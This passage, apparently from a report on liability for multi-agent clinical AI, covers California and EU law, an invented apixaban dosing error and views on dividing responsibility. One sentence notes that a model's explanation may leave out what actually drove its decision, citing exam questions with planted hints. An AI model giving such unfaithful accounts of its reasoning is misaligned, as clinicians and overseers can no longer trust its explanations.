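Under the second rule, an executor in California couldn't change the warfarin dose by itself, however good its record, but a planner could propose the change for a doctor to sign. The hospital would also need to be careful about who receives the agent's instructions. The planner in the warfarin case asked a nurse to telephone the patient. If it had given the call to an unlicensed assistant and guided the assessment of the bleeding, that might have broken the law. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) lists what remains exempt, including reminders and automated messages that involve no professional judgement.

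The first rule protects only a clinician's *ability* to exercise independent judgement, although Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises it as requiring steps to ensure that the clinician *exercises* that judgement. One of the stricter earlier drafts shown in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. Legislators softened this requirement to "reasonable steps" and later removed it. The final law sets no minimum time or evidence for a review, so a doctor who could have refused a proposal but approved it in five seconds may satisfy the law.

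Medical boards can discipline doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that hospitals and clinics will now be accountable, along with developers, for how AI behaves in patient care.

A second law, SB 503, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers and hospitals to look for and reduce bias in decision-support systems. Developers must give hospitals documents about the training data, performance and intended uses. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503*, these documents must also include recommendations on how to use and monitor the system. A hospital could use these recommendations when it writes the reviewer agent's rules, and a patient's lawyer could later ask whether the hospital followed them.

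#### The vetoed rule on missed overrides

The California bill AB 2575 would have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker had failed to override the software. Holland & Knight describe the rule as also covering those who modify, select or deploy a system, which would include many hospitals. Nurses and a labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

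The governor vetoed it. He objected to the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence and to giving the state's labour commissioner, who has no medical expertise, a role in judging standards of care. These objections seem to concern the bill's protection of workers from retaliation more than its liability rule. He encouraged legislators to try again. For now, a developer sued in California can argue that the real cause of the injury was the doctor's failure to override the AI.

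#### Other states

Other state laws cover narrower areas. Texas lets clinicians use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Illinois bars AI from making independent decisions in psychotherapy. California limits how far health insurers can use AI to decide whether treatment is necessary, and requires providers to tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2024).

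Utah, by contrast, lets officials relax state rules for a company during a supervised trial, which allowed Doctronic's system to renew prescriptions. Anderson told Tanner that the state was also considering shared liability. Federal law still requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to give the drug, and courts haven't decided whether a renewal by software under a state waiver meets that requirement.

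### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a system, usually its developer, and on the "deployer", such as a hospital. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. The vast majority of AI medical devices need this assessment, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

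These duties aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second date, now part of *Article 113* of the Act, is the one that matters for most clinical agents.

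#### Oversight and logs

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For a clinical agent, this means they must at least be able to refuse a proposal and halt the executor.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the developer if the system may be dangerous. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read each case, though the Act doesn't specify how much. Article 26 is still more demanding than California's rule, because it concerns the people who do the checking as well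 as their freedom to disagree.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Logs kept only for that minimum would be gone by the time a patient discovered an injury a year later. The Act doesn't specifically require a copy of the clinician's screen or the frozen patient data. The US privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but not to record an agent's reasons for a proposal.

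Under Article 25, a hospital that builds its own agent takes on the developer's duties if it changes the purpose of a general system in a way that makes the system high-risk, for example by turning an office assistant into a dosing tool.

#### Overlap with the device rules

Medical device developers lobbied to have the AI requirements handled entirely through device law. Legislators refused, so both the AI Act and device law will apply, but they agreed to reduce duplication. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

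The new provision, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the requirements for logging and the design of human oversight. It leaves out Article 26, which sets out hospitals' duties. Device makers may therefore end up with fewer duties under the Act, while hospitals keep all of theirs.

### Europe's medical device rules

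The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it classifies software by the harm it could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that proposes warfarin doses could well be in class III, since a wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed.

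EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Software that ranks treatment options might need no FDA review, but in the EU it would usually need assessment by an outside body. The manufacturer must also provide clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents.

Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They can't pass these devices on to other organisations. Taylor Wessing also describe a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

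### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI supplied over the internet. US courts are still working out whether software counts as a product.

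Liability is strict, which means that the patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The patient must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Several of the rules matter for agents:

- **Evidence:** a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
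- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it.
- **Components:** the maker of a defective component, such as a language model inside the planner, can be liable along with the maker of the whole system.
- **Updates:** a developer can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software is under its control.
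- **Other people's mistakes:** the developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm.

The last rule gives patients much of what AB 2575 would have given them in California. If a defective planner missed the second drug and the doctor missed it too, the man could claim full compensation from the developer. The developer might then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

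The directive covers only products, so national law still governs claims over a doctor's or hospital's care. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient may also struggle to prove from one wrong answer that a product is defective, because every language model makes some mistakes.

### Few countries have specific standards

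Becker's Hospital Review reports that only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI in health when the World Health Organization surveyed its European region. The survey, released in November 2025, also found that legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adopting AI.

Patients in a country without such a standard can still seek a remedy under ordinary negligence and product liability law. But a hospital can't easily predict how a court would apply that law to an agent, which makes it harder to buy insurance or negotiate a contract with a developer. The new directive should reduce the uncertainty about developers' liability in EU countries, but it does much less to clarify clinicians' liability.

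### What courts haven't decided

No well-known judgment has divided responsibility for one clinical decision among several agents and the people who supplied, configured and supervised them. Suppose one company builds the planner, another supplies its language model and a third builds the reviewer, while the hospital writes the reviewer's rules. The planner misses the second drug, the reviewer approves the plan, and the doctor signs it. Every defendant could argue that someone else should have stopped the error. In the EU, the patient can claim the full amount from any company liable for a defective product. US states differ on whether a court can make one defendant pay the whole sum or only its share.

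It's also uncertain how much having a reviewer agent would help a hospital's legal defense. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the second check showed reasonable care. The patient's expert could answer that the reviewer and the agent it checked ran on the same model and tended to miss the same errors, and ask whether the hospital had tested for this.

Under the EU directive, a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Replacing the reviewer agent's language model might count as a substantial modification. Lowering a confidence cutoff from 0.95 to 0.9 probably wouldn't, but it could let through an order that injures a patient.

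Courts also have to decide how a doctor's approval affects liability when software chose the evidence on the screen. A judge could treat the approval as an independent decision that breaks the causal link between the planner's error and the injury, or as the foreseeable result of an incomplete summary. The decision may depend on whether the hospital kept a copy of the screen. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, but those penalties may not apply to a hospital that never recorded the screen.

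## Dividing responsibility for a high-risk decision

Courts haven't settled who is responsible for a mistake that passes through several agents, so a hospital has to divide responsibility before the system goes live. This is hard because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

### Four senses of responsibility

- **Doing the task** means carrying out the work, such as calculating a dose.
- **Having authority** means having the right to decide whether an action happens, and to stop it.
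- **Answering for the result** means explaining the decision, accepting criticism or discipline if it was wrong, and putting the problem right.
- **Paying for harm** means compensating the patient.

Even without AI, different parts of the responsibility for a decision can fall to different people. A trainee doctor may write a prescription under a senior doctor's authority. If it harms the patient, both doctors may have to answer for it, while the hospital's insurer pays compensation.

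Software can do the task and act with delegated authority, as when a hospital lets an agent send routine referrals on its own. A person sets the limits of that authority, can withdraw it at any time, and remains responsible for having granted it.

Software can't be held accountable for a result. A model can write an explanation or an apology, but it has no licence to lose, and its explanation may leave out what drove the decision, as happened in the exam questions with planted hints. It also can't pay compensation, because it owns nothing. Legislators could let AI systems own assets by making them legal persons, as companies are. Somebody would still have to supply the money, so the main effect might be to limit how much that person could lose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most advanced robots, but it never became law.

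### An invented case: the old weight

The patient and the hospital in this case are invented, but the dosing rule is real. A woman of 82 has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. She needs apixaban, an anticoagulant. The usual dose on the US label for her condition is 5 mg twice a day. The label halves this to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

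- they are 80 or older
- they weigh 60 kg or less
- their serum creatinine is at least 1.5 mg/dL.

She meets the first criterion, and her creatinine is only 1.0, so the dose depends on her weight. She weighs 58 kg and should get 2.5 mg. But her chart shows 64 kg, which a nurse entered 14 months ago, and nobody has weighed her since.

The planner reads the old weight and drafts the full dose. The reviewer applies the label's rule correctly to the same 64 kg and approves the plan. The doctor's screen shows the patient's age, weight and creatinine, but not when she was weighed. He has 30 more proposals waiting and signs after six seconds. The executor sends the order as he signed it. Three weeks later, she has a serious bleed.

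| Step | Who knew? | Who could have prevented the error? | Who had authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Nobody at the hospital knew that she had lost weight, though the chart held the date of the old reading | Clinic staff, by weighing her | The clinic manager, who sets the routine for new prescriptions |
| Planning | The developer should have known that charts contain old readings | The developer, by making the planner ask for a recent weight | The developer over the planner's design, and the hospital over its use |
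| Review | The pharmacist who wrote the rule knew that weight could decide the dose | The pharmacist, by limiting how old the weight could be | The chief pharmacist, who approves the rules |
| Sign-off | The doctor saw 64 kg but no date | The doctor, by asking for a new weight, or the hospital, by showing the date and shortening the queue | The doctor over this order, and the chief medical officer over the queue |
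| Execution | Nobody | Nobody at this step, because the order matched what the doctor signed | The head of clinical IT, who controls the executor's permissions |

The reviewer added no protection because it checked the planner's arithmetic but not its evidence. A better rule would return "unknown" when the dose depends on a weight recorded more than, say, three months ago. A nurse would then weigh the patient before the plan proceeded.

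The hospital had most of the chances to prevent the error, but the doctor is also partly to blame. A weight of 64 kg is close to the cutoff, and a doctor who prescribes apixaban to people in their eighties should know that a low weight can mean halving the dose.

### Five views of who should answer

#### The clinician who signs

The simplest rule holds the doctor who signed responsible for everything. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, has published principles that come close to this, as the AMA reads them. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld told Law360 that under these principles the physician ought to be "solely liable" for harm from AI tools, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. The federation began work on new recommendations in October 2026, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, so its position may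 change.

The rule has advantages. The patient knows whom to ask for an explanation, and a doctor who can't pass the blame has a strong reason to read carefully. When people share responsibility, each may assume that somebody else has checked. A speaker on an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics said that doctors using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though she also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

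The main objection is that the doctor takes the blame for things he didn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light led the operators to think a valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The doctor in the apixaban case was in a similar position, because his screen presented an old measurement as if it were current.

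Making doctors fully responsible also doesn't make them good at finding errors. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes an experiment in which 225 physicians worked through written cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of them noticed the manipulation.

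Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends doctors, warns that clinicians could face a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). A 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum* made a similar argument and called the doctor's position a "no-win" scenario, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*

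Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody forced the doctor to sign. He could have asked for a new weight, and he should answer for not doing so. But if he answers for everything, the hospital has less reason to shorten his queue, and the developer has less reason to show the date on his screen.

#### Whoever had control and knowledge

The AMA's October framework is based on the principle that responsibility should depend on what each party controlled and knew. The AMA's brief of 29 October 2026 applies this principle to liability and gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

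*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a clause makes the hospital or the doctor cover claims against the vendor, it separates responsibility from control, because the vendor controls the design while someone else pays for its faults.

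An economic argument also supports this view. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Suppose a hospital starts 20,000 prescriptions a year for which the patient's weight matters. If doctors spend 30 seconds on each one checking when the patient was weighed, they use about 167 hours a year. A programmer might add an automatic check in a day, and fatigue wouldn't affect the check.

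The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for some harms caused by machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People normally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning, neither can fully do so. Blaming either one then seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless.

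The apixaban case has no such gap, because anyone who works with medical charts could have predicted that some weights would be out of date, even if nobody could have predicted every sentence the planner would write. A planner that passed every reasonable test and then proposed a bizarre dose for one patient would be a better candidate for a gap. Even then, somebody chose to use an unpredictable planner for high-risk work and can answer for that choice. It is less clear whether that is the same as answering for the patient's injury, since a patient could be injured even if the hospital's choice was careful and defensible.

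Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a way to prevent such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** its actions must trace back to at least one human, in its design or use, who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

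The apixaban system failed the tracking condition because it responded to a weight recorded 14 months earlier, while the doctor's reason for choosing a dose would have been the patient's current size. It probably failed the tracing condition too. The doctor had authority but may not have known that the reviewer relied on the same weight as the planner, and the pharmacist understood the rule but took no part in this prescription. A signature is therefore not enough for meaningful control. A system that acts without one could still satisfy both conditions if a person understood it well and had designed its limits properly.

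Dividing responsibility may also leave an injured patient with several people who each accept a small part of the blame. The division works only if the hospital assigns each part to a named person before any injury occurs.

The AMA, which represents doctors, also has an interest in the outcome. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, that organisation would be responsible for harmful errors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect doctors who decline to use a tool or follow its advice, which would remove half the dilemma Medical Protection describes.

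The case for a shield is strongest when a doctor can't check the information behind a recommendation. The AMA's example, as Bettelheim reports it, is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which is close to the apixaban case. But much would depend on what "as intended" means. Hardly any doctor would qualify if the developer's instructions said to verify every input, whereas a six-second signature might be enough if they only asked doctors to read the summary. A fairer shield would cover only doctors who checked what they reasonably could.

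#### The hospital as an enterprise

In *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System* (1994), Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued that hospitals, rather than individual doctors, should be liable for malpractice against their patients. Their argument applies well to clinical agents because the hospital chooses the system, connects it to the chart, writes or approves the reviewer's rules and decides how many cases each doctor must sign. The hospital also sees errors across many doctors, so it can spot a pattern that no individual would notice. Under hospital liability, the patient can also bring one claim without first working out which part of the system failed.

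The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Law360 that hospital systems should bear some of the liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring models' performance, because flaws are hard to identify in a "black box". Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that the health systems his group talks to are "deeply concerned" about using agents in high-risk cases.

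This objection is strong when the fault lies inside the model, but a person can see that a patient's weight was recorded 14 months ago without understanding how a language model works. For faults the hospital couldn't have found, it can pay the patient and then recover the money from the developer, if its contract allows this. A small rural clinic may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract, which is a good argument for setting minimum terms by law.

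Doctors might also become careless if the hospital always pays. But a licensing board could still discipline a doctor who signs orders without reading them, because professional accountability is separate from financial liability.

#### The developer, when the system acts alone

If no clinician reviews an action, the developer seems like the natural party to hold responsible. It designed the agents, knows the results of its own tests, and can correct a fault at every hospital at once. Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its prescription pilot suggests that some companies will accept part of this responsibility. Anderson told Tanner that more technology companies may accept shared liability, particularly for semi-autonomous uses.

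It is hard to decide when a system counts as acting alone. A developer that answers only for unreviewed actions can avoid responsibility by adding a "confirm" button, even if nobody has time to review the action properly before pressing it. A contract can have a similar effect. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

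A better test of responsibility is whether a clinician had a realistic chance to stop the action. If the doctor had only seconds and saw only the planner's own summary, the system was close to acting alone, whatever the contract said. The hospital would then be responsible for giving the doctor too little time, and the developer for providing too little information.

The developer shouldn't automatically be held responsible for everything an autonomous system does, either. A hospital may have given the system bad data or used it for patients the developer had excluded. And if developers had to pay for every bad outcome, including those that good care couldn't have prevented, they might refuse to serve the sickest patients.

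#### Insurance or a no-fault fund

The last view is that injured patients should be compensated whether or not anyone can prove fault, because they need money for care either way. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries through a public scheme since 1974, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The scheme includes injuries caused by medical treatment. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021), by Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh, discusses no-fault schemes as one of several options for AI.

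The apixaban case illustrates why this might help. Apixaban can cause serious bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose that each year 4 in 100 patients like her have a serious bleed on the lower dose, and 6 in 100 on the higher one. These figures are invented. Of the six who bleed on the higher dose, four would have been expected to bleed anyway, so the chance that the error caused her bleed is:

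(6 − 4) / 6 = about 33%

Courts usually ask whether the error more likely than not caused the injury. On these figures she could lose her claim even though everyone agrees the dose was wrong. A fund could pay everyone who bled after such an error, or pay each of them a third of their losses. Patients wouldn't need to prove fault, but the fund would still have to decide which injuries to cover, so there would still be arguments about causes.

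To answer the usual objection that hospitals and developers take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes, the fund could charge higher contributions to those with worse records, as insurers do. Compensation doesn't give the patient an explanation or correct the system, so a separate investigation would still have to find out what went wrong.

These views conflict less when compensating the patient is separate from assigning responsibility for the error. The hospital or a fund can compensate the patient quickly, while the people who controlled each step remain accountable for their own part in the error.

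### Four changes to the case

**Suppose the doctor overrode a warning** from the reviewer that the patient's weight was 14 months old. He knew about the problem and could have stopped the order, so his share of the responsibility is much larger. The hospital's share depends on how many warnings it sends him. If he had already seen 60 that day and 57 were irrelevant, the hospital had made it likely that he would miss the important one. His reason for overriding the warning also matters. If he decided that a delay would leave the patient at risk of a stroke, started treatment and arranged for a nurse to weigh her the next morning, he could defend that decision even if it turned out badly.

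Suppose the product checked how old each patient's recorded weight was, and the hospital disabled that check because it sent too many patients to be weighed. The person who approved the change then answers for most of the harm. There may have been a good reason, such as a shortage of nurses, but the hospital needed another safeguard, such as showing the doctor the date of the weight. If nobody told the doctor that the check was off, he could reasonably have relied on it. The developer has a smaller share of the responsibility, unless it let customers disable a safety check without explaining the danger.

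**A model update caused the error.** This time a nurse weighed the patient that morning, so the chart has both 58 kg and 64 kg. The planner used to take the most recent weight, but since an update it takes the first one listed. The reviewer gets the weight from the planner and doesn't check the chart. If the developer released the update without telling the hospital, the developer is responsible for most of the harm. If it gave notice and the hospital skipped its tests, the hospital shares the responsibility. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes a similar division, in which developers must disclose updates and health systems must test the software locally, including after every significant update. The doctor is least responsible for this error, though he could have caught it if the screen had shown both weights.

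**No clinician was involved.** Suppose the hospital let the agents start apixaban without a clinician's sign-off. Starting apixaban was a high-risk decision, so the executive who approved that level of autonomy is responsible for it. The developer is also responsible if it sold the system for unsupervised prescribing, because it was then claiming that the planner and reviewer were safe enough without a doctor. If the hospital removed the sign-off against the developer's instructions, the developer's share of responsibility is much smaller. It would be unfair to blame the doctor whose name appears on the prescription only because the ordering system requires one.

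### What contracts and insurance can do

A contract between a hospital and a developer can settle how they split the cost of a claim, but it can't bind the patient. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) explains that an indemnity doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and that the vendor almost certainly caps the amount. If a court orders the hospital to pay the apixaban patient $900,000 and the developer's indemnity is capped at the annual licence fee of $200,000, the hospital still has to pay the remaining $700,000.

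Who indemnifies whom matters as much as the amount. If the hospital had promised to cover the developer's losses, it would pay even for a fault in the planner's design. In a KevinMD opinion piece (2026), a doctor objects to terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, and urges vendors to offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification. Vendors have reason to resist, since they can't control how each hospital uses the product. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that they may refuse broad indemnities, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for others.

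A reasonable compromise is for each party to cover the losses it could have prevented. The developer would cover design faults and unannounced updates, and the hospital would cover bad data, disabled checks and overloaded reviewers. The contract should also specify who pays while they argue about the cause, because otherwise the patient may wait years for compensation.

This division depends on good records. Observer describes a future chain of health agents in which each company can use its log to show that it wasn't at fault, but nobody records the handovers. The same could happen in the apixaban case if different companies supplied the planner and the reviewer. Their logs would show that the planner copied the chart's weight correctly and that the reviewer applied the dosing rule correctly, but not that the date was lost between them. The contract should therefore require both companies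 to log what they sent and received, and to give the hospital access to those logs after an injury.

An indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it cannot pay. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Until such laws exist, a hospital can demand proof of insurance before it signs a contract, and check that the policy covers decisions made without a clinician. Hospitals and doctors should check that their own policies cover these decisions too.

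### Naming one person or body for each job

For each part of the work, one human or body should answer to the patient and to investigators. Others may also be at fault, but this person or body has to explain what happened and make sure somebody fixes the problem. The hospital should record the name of the person who holds each post, not just the job title, and every committee needs a named chair.

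Nobody should answer for something they had no power to change. The table therefore lists what each person or body needs to have that power, and who answers if someone else took it away. In the original apixaban case, the chief pharmacist would answer for a rule that ignored how old the weight measurement was. The chief medical officer would answer for the sign-off, because the doctor didn't have enough time and his screen didn't show the date of the weight. The developer's chief medical officer would have to explain why the planner didn't ask for a recent weight. The doctor would still have to explain why he signed so quickly, but he wouldn't take all the blame.

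| Work | Who answers for it | What they need | When someone else answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer's chief medical officer | Test results, error reports from every hospital that uses the planner, and the power to withdraw it | The hospital's chief medical officer, if the hospital used the planner outside its stated purpose |
| Execution | The hospital's head of clinical IT | Control over the executor's permissions and a way to halt it at once | The ordering system's vendor, if its software altered a correct request |
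| Review | The hospital's chief pharmacist, for drug orders | The final say over the rules, including any request to switch one off | The executive who disabled a check against the pharmacist's advice |
| Sign-off | The clinician who signs | Enough time, the source evidence with its dates, any objections from the agents, and the power to refuse | The hospital's chief medical officer, if the clinician lacked any of these |
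| Updates | The hospital's AI safety committee | Advance notice of every change, and the right to keep the old version until tests are complete | The developer's chief medical officer, if the developer changed the model without notice |
| Monitoring | The hospital's patient safety committee | Incident reports, a sample of cases that nobody flagged, and the power to suspend the system | The developer's chief medical officer, if the developer concealed failures at other hospitals |
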